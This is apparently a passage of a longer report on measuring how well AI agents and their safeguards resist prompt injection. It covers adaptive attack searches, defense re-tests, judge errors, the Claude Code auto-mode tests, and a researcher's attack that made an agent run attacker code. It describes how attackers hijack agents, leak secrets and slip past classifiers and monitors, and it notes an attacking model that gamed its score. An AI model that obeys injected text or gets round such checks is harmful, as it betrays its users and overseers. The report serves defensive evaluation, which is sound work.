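Developers can also generate thousands of attacks and train an agent to resist them. He et al. tested whether training on a larger collection of attacks gives better protection. They used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it for each one that succeeds. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B in 560 practice cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

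The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection. They then attacked both copies in 40 AgentDojo cases with three methods not used in training. One method used fixed attacks, and the other two rewrote their attacks up to about 250 times per case. Under whichever method worked best, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 cases and the other copy in 11.

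Because running so many attempts is expensive, He and colleagues chose a small sample of cases in which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The results therefore do not estimate how often either copy would fail across the whole benchmark.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. In two of these three further comparisons, the tool with more attacks again produced the weaker agent, but only by one or two cases. In the third, it produced the stronger agent by one case. The two collections for Llama were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. So the evidence that a much larger collection can give worse protection comes mainly from the first comparison.

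He et al. attribute this to the larger collection mostly repeating a few techniques. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it. Both tools try to encourage variety by comparing wording, but RL-Hammer's designers had already found that their tool could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on another attack tool, also cites this problem. If most of the 7,132 attacks were rewordings, training on them would fix a few vulnerabilities and leave others. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that buyers who hear of thousands of successful attacks should ask how many were essentially the same.

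To check the explanation, He and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks by technique and rate how well those techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the rating for RL-Hammer's attacks levelled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rating for PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgments, and the researchers do not claim that repetition was the only cause.

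The proposed fix, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique new to the collection. On Qwen3-4B it produced 8,299 attacks, more than either rival, and attackers hijacked the model trained on them in only eight of the 40 cases. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. But PIPETTE's collection was both larger and more varied, so the result does not isolate the effect of variety.

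The full system also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. He and colleagues tried the two rewriting methods on three models trained this way. The stronger method succeeded in 2.5% to 10% of the 40 cases, compared with 17.5% to 92.5% before training. Most models kept their utility, and Qwen3-4B's rose slightly, from 61.9% to 65.0%. However, the attacks came from a small language model with no instructions specific to PIPETTE, and He and colleagues accept that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often.

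The same experiments show that a saturated test can miss differences between defenses. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, five kinds of fixed attack succeeded in an average of 0.48% of AgentDojo cases against PIPETTE and 0.52% against a rival defense called SecOPD, so a leaderboard based on these attacks would have shown a tie. But the stronger rewriting method succeeded in two of the 40 hard cases against PIPETTE and in 12 against SecOPD.

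### Three causes of a low score

An attack success rate near zero may mean that a system really resists attack, that the attacks are out of date, or that the developer trained the system on the attacks in the test. More than one of these can be true at once.

The easiest check is to repeat the test with the defense switched off. If the attack success rate is still near zero, as it was for Claude Haiku 4.5, the test provides no evidence that the defense works. Running the same attacks on an older model will confirm that they still work on some model. The evaluator then needs new attacks written for the system being tested. If these succeed far more often, as they did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the old score overstated the system's resistance.

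Training on the test's attacks is harder to detect, because then, too, old attacks rarely succeed and new ones succeed more often. An evaluator could tell the difference by preparing two sets of attacks that work equally well on existing models and publishing only one. If a later model resists the published set much better than the secret one, its developer probably trained it on the published attacks or close copies.

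Training records would be more direct evidence of tuning to the test. He and colleagues disclose that they used some of AgentDojo's weaker attacks early in training, and they left those attacks out of their evaluation. But training on known attacks is also a normal way to harden a model, so such records alone would not prove tuning to the test.

A search such as AutoDojo is harder to prepare for than a published list of attacks. Ma and colleagues point out that if a developer retrained a filter on AutoDojo's attacks, AutoDojo could search again for attacks that beat the new filter. New collections of attacks from competitions also help, until developers train on them.

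The best test evidence that a system really resists attacks is an adaptive attack that works on other systems but fails on this one, provided the system does not lose much utility. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports running the same kind of automated search against several models in AgentDojo, with a success rate of 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and about 5% against GPT-5. Because the search found working attacks against Qwen3-4B, its low success rate against GPT-5 is some evidence that GPT-5 resists them. Attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so a test that reused only those attacks would have made it look even more robust.

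The cause remains uncertain for Claude Haiku 4.5. AutoDojo raised the number of successful attacks from one to seven out of 389 cases, which suggests some real resistance to an attacker with limited resources. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also among the most resistant models of its time until specialists wrote attacks for it.

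## Twelve defenses re-tested by adaptive attackers

CAISI's new attacks overturned the score of one model that had no added defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations reported a similar exercise on twelve published defenses, later published at USENIX Security 2026. The new attacks' success rates were mostly above 90%, which is strong evidence against relying on static tests. But an adaptive test doesn't necessarily yield one trustworthy number, because the rates varied with the underlying model, the attacker and the counting method.

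### Four kinds of defense

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds a computer-optimized instruction against jailbreaks. Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters: ProtectAI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. AutoDojo also attacked ProtectAI and PIGuard.

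The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags an attack if the answer omits the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the content it read, not the user.

### How the attacks worked

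Every attack in the study repeats four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and people. For each defense, they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed.

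On AgentDojo, the search could query the defended agent at most 800 times per scenario. A second language model rated each failed attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain verdict of success or failure would have given the search nothing to improve on. Against filters, the search also used the filter's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a commercial product might not see.

The reinforcement learning attack beat RPO on 98% of harmful requests, Circuit Breakers on 100%, and StruQ in every case tested. The table shows some of the AgentDojo results, from 80 cases in three of its four environments. The static attack is AgentDojo's main attack, and utility is measured on all of the benchmark's user tasks.

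| Defense | Model | Utility | Static attack, success | Adaptive search, success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 76.3% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
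| ProtectAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

MetaSecAlign shows the gap between static and adaptive results most clearly. The static attack succeeded against the ordinary Llama model in 35% of cases, and the search succeeded in 100%. Retraining lowered the static attack's success rate by 30 points but the search's by only four. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training did help those classifiers.

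Like Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack without any defense, so only the adaptive search could reveal differences between defenses on it. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits their Gemini results better than their GPT-5 Mini result. They also warn that the search's results vary a lot from run to run, so part of the 28-point difference may be due to chance.

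The median number of queries is an incomplete measure of the attacker's effort because it leaves out the scenarios in which the search failed. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the median was 73.5 queries among the 47% of scenarios that the search broke. Counting all scenarios, the median would be above 800, because the search broke fewer than half of them. The published figure makes this combination look about as easy to break as PIGuard on Llama 3.3 70B, given more queries, even though the search used its whole budget on the typical scenario without breaking it.

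That budget was not a hard limit on the method. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would also break GPT-5 Mini in most cases, though they did not test this.

### Robustness bought with lost utility

PIGuard had the lowest success rate for adaptive attacks of any defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74.2% to 39.2%. A filter that removes anything resembling an instruction will stop some attacks, but it will also remove instructions the user wanted the agent to read. ProtectAI reduced task completion by just as much and lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by only ten points.

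In some cases ProtectAI wrongly flagged the secret that the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and deleted it before it reached the agent, so the agent could not leak it. Nasr and colleagues excluded these attacker goals from ProtectAI's results. Including them would have counted false alarms as successful protection.

The trade-off can be expressed as the drop in attack success for each extra point of wrongly refused requests. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, calculated this ratio for jailbreaks on two small open models, using 250 harmless requests worded to sound harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio against an adaptive attacker was 11.7 for a simple safety reminder, 6.3 for spotlighting and 2.9 for a defense with several layers.

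These trade-off estimates are shaky. On Qwen, the reminder added only three refusals out of 250 requests. On the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, it gained only about 2.1 points, slightly less than Spotlighting did.

Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to avoid this drawback by applying their defense only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labeled 116 of 300 harmful requests safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks. The team then applied the defense to every request, and wrongful refusals on Qwen rose from 9.6% to 19.6%.

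### One contest, two headlines

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AgentDojo agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defense was running.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of the attacks people submitted succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model. The participants together broke all 29, and the search broke 69%. From these results, MELON's designers could truthfully say that it stopped 99.6% of the attacks submitted against this model, while a critic could truthfully say that no defense in the comparison survived.

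The success rate per submission combines attempts by experts and beginners, and the contest's rules may have distorted it further. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% without Spotlighting to 43.7% with it, and PromptGuard seemed to more than double it. Each of these results comes from a single pairing of user task and attacker goal, which is too little evidence to conclude that the defenses made attacks easier.

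The comparison of 100% with 69% is also slightly unfair to the search, because it sets a crowd, usually of fewer than 500 people per scenario, against one run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The contest therefore shows that many people trying independently break more scenarios than one program does, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a typical skilled attacker would.

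### Retrying and adapting

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static test and can learn from each one. Bayoumi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two advantages. Their layered defense tells the model to treat the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the same model review its answer in a fresh context before releasing it. The attacker was another small language model, Mistral-7B, with up to ten attempts at each harmful request.

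On a random sample of 100 requests to Qwen2.5-7B, the team also ran a version of the attacker that never saw the answers and learned only that each attempt had failed. The table shows how many requests each attack succeeded on.

| Defense | Static attack, one attempt | Ten attempts, answers hidden | Ten attempts, answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

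With the layered defense on, 30 of the 37 additional successes came from retrying and seven from reading the answers, and those seven could be due to chance. When the team repeated the full attack with a new random seed, the totals were the same, but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome. Less informative refusals would therefore have helped little here.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, provides similar evidence. In early experiments, an attacker that learned over ten turns did no better than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts for ten independent repeats of its first turn.

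In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) found the opposite. They gave attackers 15 attempts in three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without that history won none. Attacker strength may explain part of the disagreement, since Jain and colleagues built their benchmark around leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which can probably learn more from a refusal than Mistral-7B can. The tasks also differed. How much adapting adds beyond retrying seems to depend on both the attacker and the task.

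The attack success rate after one round is a poor guide to the rate after 15. In the main experiment, three leading models attacked one another in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to support tickets. Attacks succeeded in the first round 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rates were still rising.

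The defending model started each round with no memory of the previous ones, as it would if an attacker kept opening new conversations. In a separate test on three scenarios, letting the model remember earlier rounds lowered the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A vendor could improve its score considerably by testing in one long conversation, even if real attackers would start new ones.

The averages also hid opposite weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got Claude to reveal a previous user's secret 38 times and Gemini 12 times. By forging authority, they got Gemini to accept a paper 47 times but never succeeded with Claude. The overall rates, 7.9% for Claude and 16.8% for Gemini, would point a buyer whose agent handles passwords towards Claude, even though it revealed secrets more often.

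Static tests can also misrank defenses. On Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks beat the safety reminder 8.0% of the time and Spotlighting 7.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over ten attempts, Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker beat the reminder 16.3% of the time and Spotlighting 31.3%.

### Judges that attackers can fool

More attempts also give an automated judge more chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes are independent, a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful has about a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 attempts.

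*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such errors are common. People read 6,642 answers that an automated judge had counted as harmful, and rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The share depends on the mix of attacks and models in the sample. One attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, owed its apparent success disproportionately to the judge's mistakes. When the researchers tested four other judges on an even mix of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance on average.

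The paper recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This removes false successes but does not add the real ones the judge missed. Missed successes can matter more, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), which compared judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes with a precision of 83.5%, so it would report about 17% more successes than people did. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes, and the worst of them would report fewer than a tenth as many successes as people found.

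An attacker that optimizes against a score can also learn to exploit the score. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ with reinforcement learning, the attacking model learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a habit of language models, so the score was not evidence of how well the defense worked. The team checked all its attacks by hand for this reason. In the contest, AgentDojo's automatic checks also failed sometimes, and human judges ruled on appeals.

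Fixed scoring rules can also be gamed. Jain and colleagues rescored their 945 contests with a broader rule that also counted protected text in places the first rule ignored, such as refusals. Successful attacks rose from 108 to 152. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate under the first rule, but GPT-5.4 had the lowest under the broader one, at 10.8% against Claude's 15.2%. The gap under the first rule could have been due to chance, and some of the extra detections only repeated text the attacker had supplied. Even so, a company could pick whichever rule ranked its model first and defend the choice.

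### What the re-test left out

Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks, models and attacks differ across the twelve. The 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers is for jailbreaks found by reinforcement learning, while the 71% against PIGuard is for injections found by search. The study was not intended to rank the defenses, and its results don't show which would better resist the same attacker.

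Because they assumed ample computing power, their rates do not show whether a defense takes a minute or a day to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within 24 hours should not be called secure in the sense that a cipher is.

They also left out designs that plan before reading untrusted content, such as CaMeL, because most of the chosen attacks would have been bound to fail. The results for the broken defenses therefore don't apply to these designs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for designs that restrict an agent's actions. The attacker would know the defense's rules and could target both the records of where data came from and the people who approve actions. Evaluators would report utility and the number of approval requests alongside attack success, since a system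 can look safe by passing every hard decision to its user.

### An adaptive rate depends on the attacker

Some newer defenses do much better under adaptive attack than the twelve did. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues introduced RETA in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. RETA trains an agent much as PIPETTE does. Against RETA, six adaptive attack methods succeeded on average in 2.92% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defense. Utility fell by only 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B and 3.1 on Llama 3.1 8B, so RETA did not achieve this by refusing most legitimate work.

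The test used 40 cases per model, and both models are small. The strongest of the six attack methods, a search modeled on the one Nasr and colleagues used, succeeded in three of the 40 cases on Qwen3-4B. In some of the cases where the agent failed, it correctly described the planted instruction as untrustworthy but still carried it out.

Averaging over six attacks also makes every defense look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would use the best one. Against undefended Qwen3-4B, the six methods had an average success rate of 32.1%, but the search alone reached 57.5%. Against MetaSecAlign on the same model, the adaptive attacks averaged 12.5%, whereas Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had beaten the larger Llama version of MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases.

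An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense, tested its own model with the attack tool PISmith. The tool got no signal to distinguish better attacks from worse ones, so it never improved. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

The choice of attacking model alone can change a defending model's loss rate several times over. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 14.3% of contests when another copy of Claude attacked it and 2.9% when GPT-5.4 did. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) replaced the single attacking model with teams of agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts. The researchers tested only whether an injection could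 trigger an unrelated, usually harmless action, so that a model could not pass merely by recognizing a dangerous one. Every model they tested, including four versions of Gemini without their external protections, became easier to hijack as the attacker became more capable.

An attack success rate measured with adaptive attackers goes out of date as attackers improve, and outsiders can seldom repeat the test to update it. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers withhold their attack code or attacking models for fear of misuse. They found only one adaptive attacker that others could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded, even against the previous generation of models.

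## Claude Code's auto mode: no successes in 720 attempts

A company that wants a credible score for its product's robustness can pay an outside firm to attack it. In 2026 Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to do this for Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. A few weeks after Anthropic published that result, a security researcher used a different kind of attack to get past the safeguard the firm had tested.

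### What auto mode does

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To avoid the prompts, users could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, but they had to configure it for each new capability. They could also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

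Auto mode replaces approval prompts with two automatic checks. Probes scan what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, and add a warning when something looks like an injected instruction. A classifier examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

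On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A week earlier, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company argued that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It cited the Trajectory Labs test, a red-teaming exercise, a study of human reviewers and an analysis of real sessions.

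### The Trajectory Labs test

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

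The firm also attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts under Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, and in 19.03% under Full Access, which lets the agent act without review. Those rates correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720 attempts.

Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios, so it could not have tuned auto mode to them directly, and the Codex results show that the attacks still worked on a current model. But nobody revised an attack after it failed against Opus 5 or after auto mode blocked it. The newer Claude models therefore faced a static test, with attacks much easier to resist than those Nasr and colleagues fitted to each of their twelve defenses. Anthropic may also have fixed some of the weaknesses in Opus 4.7 that the attacks exploited.

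Anthropic noted that Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. It also noted that both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore advised readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a product might have.

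The latest Claude models' results support that reading. With auto mode off and no additional safeguards, their average attack success rate was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Claude Haiku 4.5 posed the same problem on AgentDojo. In Codex, by contrast, Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42. The test therefore gives clearer evidence that OpenAI's safeguard works than that Anthropic's does, even though Anthropic's product scored better.

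### What a zero can rule out

A system can have a real weakness and still pass 720 attempts by luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n at 720, the bound is 0.42%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

However, ten runs of one attack in one scenario are not ten independent trials, because an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial, the bound rises to 4.1%, or about one in 25. It then applies to the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed at least once in ten attempts.

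A second test suggests that the higher bound is the safer one to use. In July 2026 Anthropic published browser results in the system card for Opus 5, its report of the new model's test results. With safeguards off and ten attempts per scenario, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They did so in only 11, so the successes were heavily concentrated in a small share of the scenarios.

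The comparison with Codex also depends on how concentrated the successes were. The 42 successes under Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios, and five scenarios against none would be weak evidence that one product is more robust. The 137 successes under Full Access must have come from at least 14 scenarios, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the models without their safeguards. Testing three Claude models does not triple the evidence for auto mode, because the models are related and faced the same attacks.

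Both bounds cover only attacks that resemble the ones in the test, as do the error bars on any static test. An attack designed specifically for auto mode could succeed 80% of the time without contradicting either bound.

### Auto mode on and off

The browser test in the Opus 5 system card is better evidence that auto mode itself does something. Anthropic ran attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments that it had kept out of training. The models worked in Claude Cowork, another of its agent products, and a program checked whether each attack had succeeded. These are the results for models that reason before they answer:

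| Model | Safeguards off, attempts | Safeguards off, scenarios | Auto mode, attempts | Auto mode, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

On Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of successful attacks from about 400 to one. This is more convincing than a zero for Opus 5 alone, because Opus 5 resisted most of the attacks unaided. Users who switch to auto mode gain less than the difference shown in the table, because Claude Cowork always runs the probes and Anthropic turned them off only for the comparison. For the scenarios with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%.

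Anthropic called this browser evaluation adaptive in July. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic described a version with 110 scenarios, no longer called it adaptive, and explained that the attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7. The browser result, like the Trajectory Labs score, therefore seems to measure resistance to attacks developed against an older model.

People who repeat a score can easily leave out such details. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credits the model, but the article explains that the zero holds only with auto mode on. A zero in one setting also may not predict the result in another. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time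 without safeguards.

### Apollo's held-out attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier, gave Anthropic a chance to fix the failures it found, and tested again. According to Anthropic, Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks and recommended improvements. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public or private.

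Apollo then tested the revised classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set was a check against tuning to the test. Suppose the classifier at first missed 12% of the held-out attacks, then caught half of those but missed 2% of the other 88%. Its new miss rate would be about 7.8%, close to the combined figure, so most of the improvement would have carried over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

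A 7% miss rate is less impressive to advertise than zero, but it is more useful to engineers because they have failures to study and the next version's score can move in either direction. Apollo's test was still fixed, because it compared the old and new classifiers on the same attacks and did not design new ones to beat the revision. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo built the attacks to find failures.

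### An attack outside the test

In late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a targeted attack that got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tried three variants five times each. Four successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%, so the reported percentages are imprecise. Even 28% is far above both bounds on the Trajectory Labs score. Rehberger described his results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

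Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That description is consistent with the August announcement, in which Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The description fits less well with a remark by Anthropic's Cat Wu the month before the announcement: "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The programmer Simon Willison quotes the remark in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

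Commentators disagreed about whether Rehberger had beaten auto mode's defense against prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first discussed the attack as a test of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. He then called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings turned its own reasonable decisions into an exploit. The Next Web presented it as another case of an agent following what it reads.

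If Willison's later view is right, the attack falls outside what Trajectory Labs measured, and the score of zero stands. But a user whose computer has run an attacker's program has been harmed either way. A buyer who wants to know how often an outsider can take over the agent needs a test that counts any attack that achieves this, whatever route it takes. That test would be harder to build, because nobody can list all the routes in advance.

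Counting only successful attacks can also hide harm that a safeguard causes. Willison reports that Rehberger saw a few runs in which Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Both recommend running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, which can limit the damage even when the classifier makes a mistake.

### The alternative is human approval

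For most users, the alternative to auto mode was also imperfect. To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. During each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

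The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a study environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. The commands were also openly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to disguise them. But the gap is so large that auto mode would probably still do better than more careful testers.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

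A safeguard could achieve such results by blocking too much, but some evidence suggests that auto mode does not. Among team and enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). People who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive, so this does not replace measuring utility in the same test as attack success.

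Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it had let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop some attacks that use malicious third-party software.

The Trajectory Labs score has one advantage over Anthropic's other evidence, because an outside firm ran the same attacks on a competitor's product. A buyer who was mainly worried about prompt injection in August 2026 had a reason to prefer Claude Code to Codex. But Anthropic paid for the test and decided to publish it, and readers cannot know whether it would have published a worse result. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed Opus 5's results over repeated attempts in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*,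 and wrote that preventing such attacks is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases.

### Later tests

In the September browser test, Anthropic again found no successful attacks on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and none on the new Fable 5.1. One attack in 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5, compared with none in the Trajectory Labs test. That result is well within the earlier bounds. The attack succeeded after the session had switched to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's products use an older model for some requests that look risky. A user who selects Fable 5 can therefore end up relying on Opus 4.8's resistance to attacks.

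The same system card shows how much a better attacker can change a score. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it 200 times in each. With the probes on, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.39% of attempts and at least once in 11 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. With the same model and the probes still on, this version succeeded in 18.21% of attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios.

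These coding tests used only the probes, without the classifier that checks actions, so they don't show how often the stronger attacker would beat the full auto mode. Anthropic considers the threat model highly permissive because the attacker trains on the test scenarios, but it plans to make the stronger version its main coding benchmark.

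## Red-teaming competitions and success by number of attempts

Gray Swan, the company behind the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests, also runs contests in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. One of them, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, included the fake marketing email described at the start. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government institutes, published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

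Gray Swan then turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Laboratories now use such benchmarks to report how an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

### What counted as a success

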